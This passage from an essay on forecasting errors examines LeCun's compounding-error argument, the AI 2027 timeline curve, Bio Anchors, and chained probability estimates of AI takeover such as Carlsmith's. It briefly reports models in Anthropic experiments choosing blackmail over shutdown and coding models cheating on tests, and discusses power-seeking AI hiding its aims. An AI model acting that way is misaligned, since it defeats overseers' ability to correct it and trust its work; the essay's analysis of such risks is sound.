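MIRI's conclusion could still be right if capable systems pick up the habits of goal-pursuers in general, but the argument then needs that as a premise, supported by evidence from actual systems. The post cites some evidence on each side. In experiments by the AI company Anthropic, models instructed to put their goal above everything else fairly often chose blackmail over being shut down. Coding models also sometimes cheat on tests, as if they wanted the code to pass. But the author, a frequent user, had never seen one push for an easier specification, which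 would also help the code pass. This is weak evidence because it is one person's experience with the models of the time, but it does concern the systems in question.

### Treating every mistake as permanent

Yann LeCun has a short argument that language models can't be reliable over long answers. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, one after another. Let e be the chance that any one token takes the answer off course. Then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

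P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, (1 − e)^n is about one in 23,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

The algebra is correct, so any fault must be in the formula's assumptions. Multiplying the same number n times is valid only if every token has the same risk of error, whatever came before it, and a single mistake makes the answer permanently wrong. You can test each assumption by dropping it and redoing the calculation.

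The first assumption to test is that the risks are equal. If a model never errs on half of its questions and has e = 0.02 on the other half, its average error rate is still 0.01, but it gets about half of its 1,000-token answers right.

Next, let the model recover. If it is off course, it gets back on course with probability r at each token. The chance that it is on course after n tokens becomes

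P(on course) = r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] × (1 − r − e)ⁿ

When r is zero, this reduces to LeCun's formula. When r = 0.1 and e = 0.01, the probability levels off at about 0.91 as the answer gets longer.

Later systems did learn to recover from mistakes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) explains that on jobs with clear tests, an AI can repeatedly notice its mistakes and try again, and can even improve the tests as it works. LeCun's argument still has some force where mistakes are hard to see. According to Redwood Research, models still have rather poor judgement on many other kinds of task and struggle to recognise their own errors. For those tasks, r in the second formula would be close to zero.

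A defender could keep the original formula and say that e has fallen. For a model to get half of its 10,000-token answers right, e would have to be about 0.00007. If e can fall that far, the formula no longer supports a pessimistic forecast, since halving e roughly doubles the length of answer that a model can get right half the time.

### A curve that sets the date by itself

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. To support the date, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

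The simpler of their two models extends a trend in *time horizons*. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had put the best model's horizon at 15 minutes for 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to faster-than-exponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They gave most of the remaining probability to a constant doubling time.

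The "10% less time" rule looks like a small adjustment. To see what it does, let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time, and α the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. The time needed for n doublings is

t = T₀ × [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] = (T₀/α) × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

Rearranging gives (1 − α)ⁿ = 1 − αt/T₀, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) ÷ ln(1 − α)

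The horizon after n doublings is H₀ × 2ⁿ, so

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when α = 0.1, so the horizon grows without limit as t approaches T₀/α and the bracket shrinks to zero. With T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, that happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028. H₀ only multiplies the result, so it doesn't affect that date. The table compares a constant doubling time with a shrinking one, then repeats the shrinking case with an implausibly low H₀. A work-year is 2,000 hours.

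| Months from start | Constant doubling time, from 15 minutes | Shrinking doubling time, from 15 minutes | Shrinking doubling time, from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours | 2 microseconds |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 work-years | 0.6 milliseconds |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 work-years | 0.8 seconds |
| 44 | 219 hours | 9 million work-years | 19 minutes |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite | infinite |

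The full model is more complicated. It draws its uncertain inputs at random thousands of times and includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research. But when one reader ran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035 because more than half of the runs used one of the other growth patterns. A physicist who blogs as titotal made the curve a central part of a long critique in June 2025.

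AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon if everything else stays fixed, but argues that anyone who lowers H₀ should also raise T₀. In its view, doublings get easier because the AI is more capable, so an AI with a much lower horizon would be at an earlier, slower part of the same curve.

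This reply works for the absurd case. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the doubling time is 4.5 months at 15 minutes, it must be about 196 months at 15 nanoseconds. The curve would then take 163 years to reach infinity, which seems much more sensible for an AI that can barely do anything.

But the forecast still depends on T₀ and α, and α was a guess. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if α is 5%, and after 30 months if it is 15%. The original model used 10% in every run with shrinking doubling times, so its stated uncertainty didn't account for uncertainty in one of the most important inputs.

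We can't determine the shape from past data either. Titotal fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points about equally well. The time horizon reached infinity before 2030 on one curve and was only a few months by then on the other. The AI Futures Project agrees that people can draw many curves through the data, and relies mainly on two conceptual arguments to support its own curve.

One of these is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, so growth must eventually be faster than exponential if such an AI ever arrives. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the acceleration begins at 15 minutes. The other is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, and an AI that has these skills for a one-year project has most of what it needs for a two-year project. Redwood Research makes a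 similar argument about programming jobs with clear tests. Titotal doubts that the argument applies to language models in general, since they learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Lifland later estimated from personal coding experience how much easier successive doublings get. These estimates imply an α of about 7% between hours and weeks and 30% between weeks and years. If they are right, a constant 10% is too high at first and too low later.

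The critique also led to corrections. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI tools had made past research slower than it would have been without AI. The cause was a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI was supposed to multiply research speed by 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Fixing this alone delayed the median by nine months. The fixes that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500. It still thinks it originally gave faster-than-exponential growth too little weight.

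### One input that moves the whole result

A single number can make a forecast badly wrong even if its structure is reasonable. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated when someone could train an AI that matches human abilities in all areas. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation the training would take, and then projected when developers would have that much. The median estimate was 2053.

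In early 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and found that most of it had held up well. Cotra had roughly predicted the enormous growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation. Her least accurate estimate was for algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She put it at 30% a year, while later estimates by the research group Epoch AI put it at about 200%, meaning that a given amount of computation goes three times as far each year.

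Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, a 68% gain in efficiency each year. Cotra then lowered the figure, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on general intelligence. According to Alexander, later research showed that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and much faster at the frontier. Cotra's adjustment was therefore in the wrong direction, though even 68% would have been far too low.

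*Effective compute* combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the methods that use it. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and Epoch's figure is 10.7-fold. The effect on the date is easy to see with a simplified version of the problem. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At a constant growth rate g, that takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years. Dividing Cotra's 3.6 by 1.3 for algorithms leaves growth of about 2.8-fold a year in computation itself, where Epoch has 3.6-fold. Changing one thing at a time gives:

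| Change | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 22 |
| Ten times less computation needed | 3.6× | 20 |
| Computation grows 3.6× a year, not 2.8× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Algorithms improve 3.0× a year, not 1.3× | 8.4× | 13 |
| Both growth rates corrected | 10.7× | 12 |

The correction to algorithmic progress moves this simplified date by almost nine years, while a tenfold error in the target moves it by less than two. Yet critics in 2020 argued mostly about the biological comparisons used to set the target, some of which were strange, such as the one based on all the computation done by every nervous system in the history of evolution.

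The real models let growth rates change over time, so their dates differ from these. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model that allowed AI to speed up its own development, and his changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030. The corrected inputs account for those 13 years, probably mostly because of algorithmic progress. The 2030 date is still a forecast and could be wrong.

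### Making the sensitivity test a routine

A *sensitivity test* changes one input of an argument or model to see how far the conclusion moves. The table above is a small one that takes a few minutes with a calculator. Cotra gave readers a tool for changing her model's inputs, but Astral Codex Ten reports that the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. One reason, which the researcher Marius Hobbhahn had pointed out, is that several central inputs were single values when they should have been ranges.

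The first step is to list every input, including choices that don't look like numbers. "Errors are permanent" is an input to LeCun's argument, and "each doubling takes 10% less time" is an input to the AI 2027 model. The inputs to an argument in words are its premises, and you can test one by supposing it is false, or true only to a small degree.

The next step is to choose a low and a high value for each input that an informed critic could defend, because a narrow range can hide a large effect. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic's second model used an estimate of the date when AI would score 1.5 on a set of research tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve that levelled off at 2.0, and reported that moving this ceiling by 0.25 shifted the date by only about half a year. But every ceiling they tried was above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the AI would never reach the target. The AI Futures Project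 defends the higher ceiling as a reasonable estimate based on METR's figures and on human scores, and it may well be, but readers still needed to know that the date depended on it.

One way to find the weak link is to change one input at a time, record each new result, and rank the inputs by how far they moved it. The highest-ranked inputs deserve most of the research time. Cotra's own account shows how easily that time can go to the wrong inputs, since algorithmic progress had received the least thought of any part of the model.

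The next step is to remove whole assumptions. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a reader who found the faster-than-exponential growth in AI 2027 suspicious and set its probability to about zero. Lifland says that without this growth, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 becomes much less likely, but still has more than a 10% chance if you accept the other assumptions. So the forecast depends heavily on the growth assumption, but rejecting that assumption alone isn't enough to rule out the early date.

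Absurd inputs are useful because you already know roughly what the answer should be. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds should be a very long way from replacing programmers. If the model gives a different answer, either its structure is wrong or the input should also have changed something else, as the AI Futures Project argued about the doubling time. The earlier radiology arithmetic used an extreme input in the same way, with software doing all of the reading.

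Inputs that depend on each other need a further run in which they change together. Running a model backwards is also worth doing when there are past data to compare the results with. This is how titotal exposed the bug that had moved the AI 2027 median by nine months.

A sensitivity test can only vary inputs the model already has. An AI safety researcher who commented on the AI Futures Project's reply thinks it more likely than not that superintelligence will need at least one more breakthrough, because current systems have made little progress on acting sensibly over long periods. If so, the forecast should include the wait for that breakthrough, which is of very uncertain length. The AI 2027 model had no input for this wait, so changing its doubling times and starting horizons could not show how much the wait matters.

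## Putting probabilities on a chain

A sensitivity test shows which links a conclusion depends on, but not how likely the conclusion is. To estimate that, a forecaster can give every link a probability and multiply them. Choosing the probabilities is much harder than multiplying them, and two careful people working from the same list of premises about AI got 5% and 69% for the conclusion.

### The product rule

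By definition, P(B|A) equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Applying this again for each new link gives the rule for a chain of n links:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × P(A₃|A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ|A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first assumes that all the earlier links hold. The product shrinks quickly even when each link looks strong:

| Probability of each link | 3 links | 5 links | 10 links |
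|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

A ten-link chain has a 50% chance of holding only if its links average about 93%. Few people are comfortable assigning a probability that high to one claim about the future, let alone to ten in a row.

The product is the probability that every link holds. The conclusion is at least that likely, because it can sometimes come true even when a link fails. The P(C|not A) term in the radiology example accounted for this possibility.

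### Six stages to a nomination

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how Silver reached that number. Trump would have to survive six stages, from an early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each one, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%.

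By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Multiplying Silver's probabilities for the two remaining stages gave 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

The 2% may still have been a reasonable forecast in August. If Silver had given 40% to each of the first four stages and 75% to the last two together, the overall probability would have been 1.9%. But his claim about the later stages looks wrong. Those probabilities should have been for a Trump who had already got through the first four stages, who would be a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August.

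Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, named this the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which people make an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying middling probabilities. One cause is that people use the probability a stage has today, when they need its probability given that all the earlier stages happened. Those who know this rule still tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes our minds much less than experiencing one. People also overlook other routes to the event. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, the convention fight, never took place.

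The remaining fault is the habit of choosing probabilities near 50%. If every stage gets such a number, adding stages lowers the overall probability, however likely the event really is. A sceptic who wants a low number therefore has a reason to keep adding stages.

Arbital adds that knowing about overconfidence can make all this worse. The market's 75% must have meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without a market to cite, a forecaster who said "90%" would have sounded overconfident.

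Yudkowsky concludes that people should abandon the method, which he calls "a doomed methodology". Whether that follows from the method's faults depends on how well people can correct for them.

### One hidden cause behind every stage

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a candidate is a much better campaigner than the experts think. If so, the candidate has a 90% chance of getting through each of six stages, rather than 40%.

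Someone who doesn't know which kind of candidate this is should give any single stage 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6%, the same as Silver's product. But the correct calculation keeps the two cases separate until the end:

P(all six) = 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 0.106 + 0.003 ≈ 0.11

The true figure is 11%, seven times the naive one. The 50% was right for each stage taken alone and wrong for every stage after the first, because each win makes it more likely that this is the strong candidate:

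| Stage | Chance beforehand that the candidate is strong | Chance of passing this stage | Chance of having passed every stage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% | 29% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% | 20% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% | 15% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% | 13% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% | 11% |

After four wins, the candidate has a 72% chance of passing the last two stages. That happens to be close to Trump's odds in the markets, although these numbers are only an illustration.

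If each of six stages has a 50% chance of success, the chance of passing all six can be anywhere from zero to 50%. It is 50% if the stages all succeed or fail together, and zero if success at one guarantees failure at another. Multiplying the six figures as if the stages were independent usually gives too low an answer, because the stages share hidden causes. The answer can also be too high, when success at one stage makes failure at the next more likely.

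### Carlsmith's six premises

The most widely discussed chain of this kind about AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity by 2070. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, make plans, and understand what power would do for them. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, reviewed the report and gave his own numbers (Soares, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*). Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

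| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
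| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** |

Carlsmith treats the 5% as very unstable. His low and high guesses for the premises give overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The report discusses the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith accepts that he may not have adjusted enough for earlier premises, that a reluctance to give high probabilities would make the total depend on the number of premises, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. He would add a percentage point or two for that last possibility. He also replies to the critics that a shorter argument may only hide conditions that still have to hold.

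As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The matching result is weaker support than it seems, because he already had the six-premise answer and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

Soares thinks the method produced much of the result. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of n steps will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those. To test himself, Soares predicted that he would give the six-premise version a lower probability than the three-premise version, for which his estimates of 85%, 95% and 95% had multiplied to 77%. His answer for six premises was 69%, and he took the difference as a sign that he too was adjusting too little.

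That self-test also shows that, at least for him, doubling the number of steps lowered the estimate by eight points. The two men's estimates differ by 64 points, so most of their disagreement is about the world rather than the number of steps. Replacing only Carlsmith's figures for the third and fifth premises with Soares's raises Carlsmith's total from 5% to 27%.

On the fifth premise, Carlsmith points to the large difference between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and the defeat of all humanity. He expects smaller disasters to provoke a strong response. Soares thinks few systems could cause a trillion dollars of damage but be unable to defeat humanity. He also expects people to waste any warning, as he thinks they wasted COVID-19's warning about pandemics. Carlsmith replied that he had been considering changing this premise, because worlds with trillion-dollar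 damage and worlds with total defeat might overlap more than he had allowed. Silver needed to make the same adjustment.

More generally, Carlsmith replied that arguments differ in how many separate conditions they contain. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should be split into stages whose probabilities are multiplied. If one factor drives several stages, he would make that factor a premise. Silver's chain, for example, could have included the premise "Trump is a very effective campaigner." For AI, Carlsmith's candidates include a very fast rise in capabilities and general incompetence in the world's response. This seems better than refusing to multiply or multiplying as if the stages were independent, because the forecaster has to name the shared cause and estimate its probability.

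One forum writer looked for hidden causes behind the answers from Carlsmith's reviewers by calculating the correlation between their probabilities for each pair of stages. The correlations were mostly positive. For example, reviewers who thought safe systems would be hard to build also tended to think that misbehaving systems would go on to take over. A general belief that technology advances in sudden jumps could explain both answers.

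However, there were only about ten reviewers, and the correlations are not independent of one another, so the usual test of significance doesn't apply. The writer advises putting almost no trust in the result. Correlated answers also don't prove that the events are correlated, because the pattern could show only that some people are gloomier than others. Still, if the gloomy reviewers turned out to be right about the early stages, that would be a reason to listen to them about the later ones.

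The writer compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. The three companies have little to do with each other, but by Thursday the trader should be much more reluctant to bet against the market on Boeing.

### Ten steps to cheap AI workers

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a longer chain to argue that little will happen soon. To count as transformative, artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and it must already exist at a large scale.

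| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
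| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they say they kept the steps general so that many different technologies could satisfy them. They also say they properly conditioned each step on the earlier ones, which raised some of their numbers and lowered others. In a world on course for AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster than today, but they also expect governments to regulate more and rivals to be more willing to go to war, which makes some later steps less likely.

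That is a fair defence of the method, and their product is a real example of success at one stage causing trouble at the next. But their figures for learning and cost are harder to defend in 2026.

The learning step is based on the observation that people learn skills over 20 or 30 years of practice, one attempt after another. An AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one at a time, learning from each, any faster than a human can. So even if AI with human-like learning arrived before 2043, it might need decades of training unless someone found a shortcut. One critic objected at the time that thousands of copies can practise in parallel and share what they learn, and that adults pick up new physical skills in tens of hours.

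For work on a computer, the critic was right. AI agents now finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and their developers did not need decades to train them. The critic's view remains more doubtful for physical skills, where practice still takes real time and a mistake can do harm. In the debate over the paper, Sanders found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on many children at once.

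The cost step assumes that a human-level AGI needs roughly as much computation as the paper attributes to a human brain. On that basis, the paper estimates that the AGI would cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware, so costs would have to fall about 40,000-fold. It estimates that hardware improvements will cut them about 100-fold at most. But the agents that now do long programming jobs cost far less than $1 million an hour, which suggests that the starting figure was far too high for a large share of intellectual work. This doesn't prove that a full AGI will be cheap, because these agents can't do everything a person can. Greater spending on each task doesn't seem to explain AI's progress either, judging by "AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable", an analysis on the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines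 in 2026?*

Some recent forecasts put major AI milestones well before 2043. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can take over a leading company's coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their medians for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. Neither milestone requires robots or a price below $25 an hour, so someone could accept both forecasts and still doubt the 2043 forecast.

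Correcting only the learning and cost steps has less effect than one might expect. If both were certain, the total would still be only 6.2%, because the other eight steps multiply to that. But the same evidence bears on those steps too. The paper says that chip production would be easy to expand if AGI needed little computation and nearly impossible if it needed a great deal. And if AGI arrived well before 2043, wars, pandemics and depressions would have less time to interfere. The figures below follow those connections, using round numbers for illustration:

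| Cumulative change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Learning and cost steps certain | 6.2% |
| Chip and power step raised from 46% to 90% | 12% |
| Each of the last five risks halved | 21% |

The chain can give a result above 10% without unreasonably high probabilities, because much of it depends on how much computation AGI needs and how soon it arrives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it couldn't, which looks true if you change one input at a time.

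### Five chances to avoid disaster

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used a shorter chain in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, sets out the five stages in a critical reply. ("Alignment" means getting an AI to want what its makers intend.) At each stage, something might prevent a catastrophe:

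- People might never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training with human feedback might be enough to make them safe (70%).
- If not, better alignment methods might work (70%).
- If those fail too, people might catch an AI attempting something terrible, shut it down and stop building more (60%).
- If none of that happens, the AI might still be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The Bulldog considers this an appalling risk and wants the world to do far more about it. The Bulldog and Harms disagree about how large the danger is, but both think it is too large to ignore.

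The Bulldog denies committing the multiple-stage fallacy. Each of his numbers is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. People also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they judge a detailed combination of events more probable than one of its parts. Even a 90% chance of failure at each of five stages would give only a 59% chance that all five fail. He also sees a difference from Silver's case. Trump's early wins made later wins very likely, but he thinks a failure of the first alignment methods doesn't make it nearly certain that everything else will fail.

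Harms answers that saying "this is conditional" doesn't make the numbers conditional. The Bulldog also defends the estimate by taking an "outside view" of each step, judging it by a general sense of how uncertain such claims are. Harms gives an example in which the same method makes doom look likely. To survive a century with superintelligence, humanity must survive every year of it. If 99% feels like a modest figure for each year, the chance of surviving all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. That implies a 63% chance of doom, based only on a vague feeling about years like 2093. Someone who splits the future into detailed stages has to think about each stage in detail.

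The Bulldog's middle stages seem the most open to this objection. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than it looked, so the better methods are less likely to work. If those methods have failed too, the AI may be good at hiding its aims, which would make it harder to catch. If the chances of success at those two stages were 40% each, instead of the Bulldog's 70% and 60%, the total would be 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 7.8%, three times as high. Judging whether an adjustment of that size is right would require evidence about actual alignment methods.

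Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out. Someone could use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, which the Bulldog separately puts at 8%. A single hostile system could threaten everyone even if nearly all the others were safe. People could also lose power gradually through competition with AI, without any open attack. Harms also objects that the 10% in the first stage includes a worldwide ban. Harms thinks it is misleading to count a ban as a reason for calm when people would have to work hard to bring one about.

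The three chains have something in common. The last column gives the typical probability of a step, meaning the single figure that would produce the same total if every step had it:

| Chain | Steps | Total | Typical step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 6 | 5% | 61% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10 | 0.4% | 58% |
| Bentham's Bulldog, as Harms reports it | 5 | 2.6% | 48% |

The chains cover different events, so we might expect their typical steps to differ more than this. If the chain for transformative AGI had six steps at its typical 58%, its total would be 3.6%, nine times the actual figure. This doesn't prove that anyone committed the fallacy, since hard questions may really have middling answers. But the three chains are consistent with the drift that Soares describes, and it would be unwise to read much into the difference between 0.4% and 5% without looking at the number of steps.

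### Why some people still multiply

Apart from Silver's, Yudkowsky's main example of bad practice was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that someone can revive them. Kaufman replied point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, had said so in a footnote, and had used those conditions in his estimates. For example, he gave a low chance that reviving people as computer simulations would prove too expensive, because a world that got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had also looked for other routes and found none that mattered, giving physical revival less than 0.1%. Nor was he looking for a low number, since he wanted cryonics to work and had set a threshold in advance above which he would have signed up.

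Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. An early version of his list, which he later fixed, also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman's general defence is that businesses do this all the time. A company estimates what share of its visitors will click on an advertisement, how many of those will open an account, and how many of those will pay. He says that such estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the company has counted thousands of customers at each step. The share of account holders who pay is also automatically conditional, since the count includes only people who opened an account. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has no such counts, so the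 success of sales estimates only weakly supports Carlsmith's method.

Another commenter jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the product rule is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so a wrong answer must come from the inputs. Someone either treated an optional step as required or failed to condition properly. The joke is a valid objection to dismissing any argument with many steps as soon as one has learned the name of the fallacy, but people may still choose bad inputs in a predictable direction.

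Experience with political forecasting suggests that people err in the opposite direction, tending to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and to react too strongly to early signs, such as a border clash that might lead to war. Asking how often a clash leads to mobilisation, and how often mobilisation leads to war, usually brings the estimate down to a better level. One forecaster, commenting on Carlsmith's report, says that good forecasters often break questions up this way, though the longest chain this forecaster remembered using had four steps.

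These observations are compatible, because splitting up a question usually lowers the estimate, which is an improvement only if the first guess was too high. Forecasters can check their estimates of war after a border clash against a long record, but there is no such record for AI takeover, and many recent errors about AI progress have been underestimates. Good results on political questions therefore shouldn't give anyone much confidence in a very low probability reached by multiplying the steps of an argument about AI.

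### Ranges in place of single numbers

A forecaster who gives a premise a 40% probability may mean anything from 5% to 80%. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that this uncertainty matters a great deal when the probabilities are multiplied. Bates asked 42 people from forums where members regularly discuss AI risk to assign probabilities to a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumes AGI arrives. With single-number estimates, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 18.7%.

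Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each run picked one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers together. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty gave 50% or more. The essay's "best estimate", a kind of average, was 1.6%.

The results cluster at the low end because a high answer can't cancel a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and if the next answer is 100%, the product stays at 1.3%. One very low answer is enough to make a whole run look safe. Bates borrows an example from Scott Alexander to show why an average can mislead here. If a coin toss determines whether there are ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none.

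The spread is worth knowing, but 1.6% is not a good estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, because it is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results a lot of weight. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 1% and an even chance that it is 40%. The probability of a catastrophe is then the ordinary average, 20.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 7.6%, and an insurer who set prices on that basis would expect to lose money. In Bates's simulations, the ordinary average stayed close to 15%, the figure the essay contest's sponsors had started with. If the inputs are independent, replacing single numbers with ranges around the same averages does not change the average of their product.

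The random mixing is also a problem because it removes any correlation between the answers. One run can combine an optimist's answer on alignment with a pessimist's answer on containment. The hidden-cause example shows that such a correlation can raise the total several times over. Carlsmith tried a rough version of the same technique and noted that it misses some correlations.

Bates also goes too far in saying that we probably live in a low-risk world because half of the runs gave a low risk. The runs are mixtures of people's opinions, and a very low opinion may be mistaken. The simulations are more useful as a sensitivity test. They suggest that one of the most informative things to learn is whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to overcome humanity. Self-described experts put the chance that people would fail to stop it at about three in four, and the other respondents gave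 roughly even odds.

### Checks on the total

Before giving a number to any stage after the first, it helps to write two or three sentences describing a world in which all the earlier stages have happened, including the most likely reason why they did. The reason often changes the number. Suppose an AI company has fixed three safety problems, each only after it caused trouble. The company has shown that it notices problems late, so it is *less* likely to prevent the fourth before it does harm, even though it fixed the first three. If it had prevented all three, it would be more likely to prevent the fourth.

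It also helps to estimate directly how likely the conclusion is, given that the first half of the chain has happened, and to compare that estimate with the product of the remaining stages. Silver's last two stages multiplied to 25%, but someone who had seriously imagined Trump getting through the first four might well have said 60% or 70%.

The next step is to merge some stages and estimate again. This works best with someone who hasn't seen the longer chain, since anyone who has will tend to reproduce the old total. If the shorter chain gives a much higher answer, either the longer chain's estimate was too low or merging the stages hid a condition. If you can't name that condition, the higher figure is probably closer to the truth.

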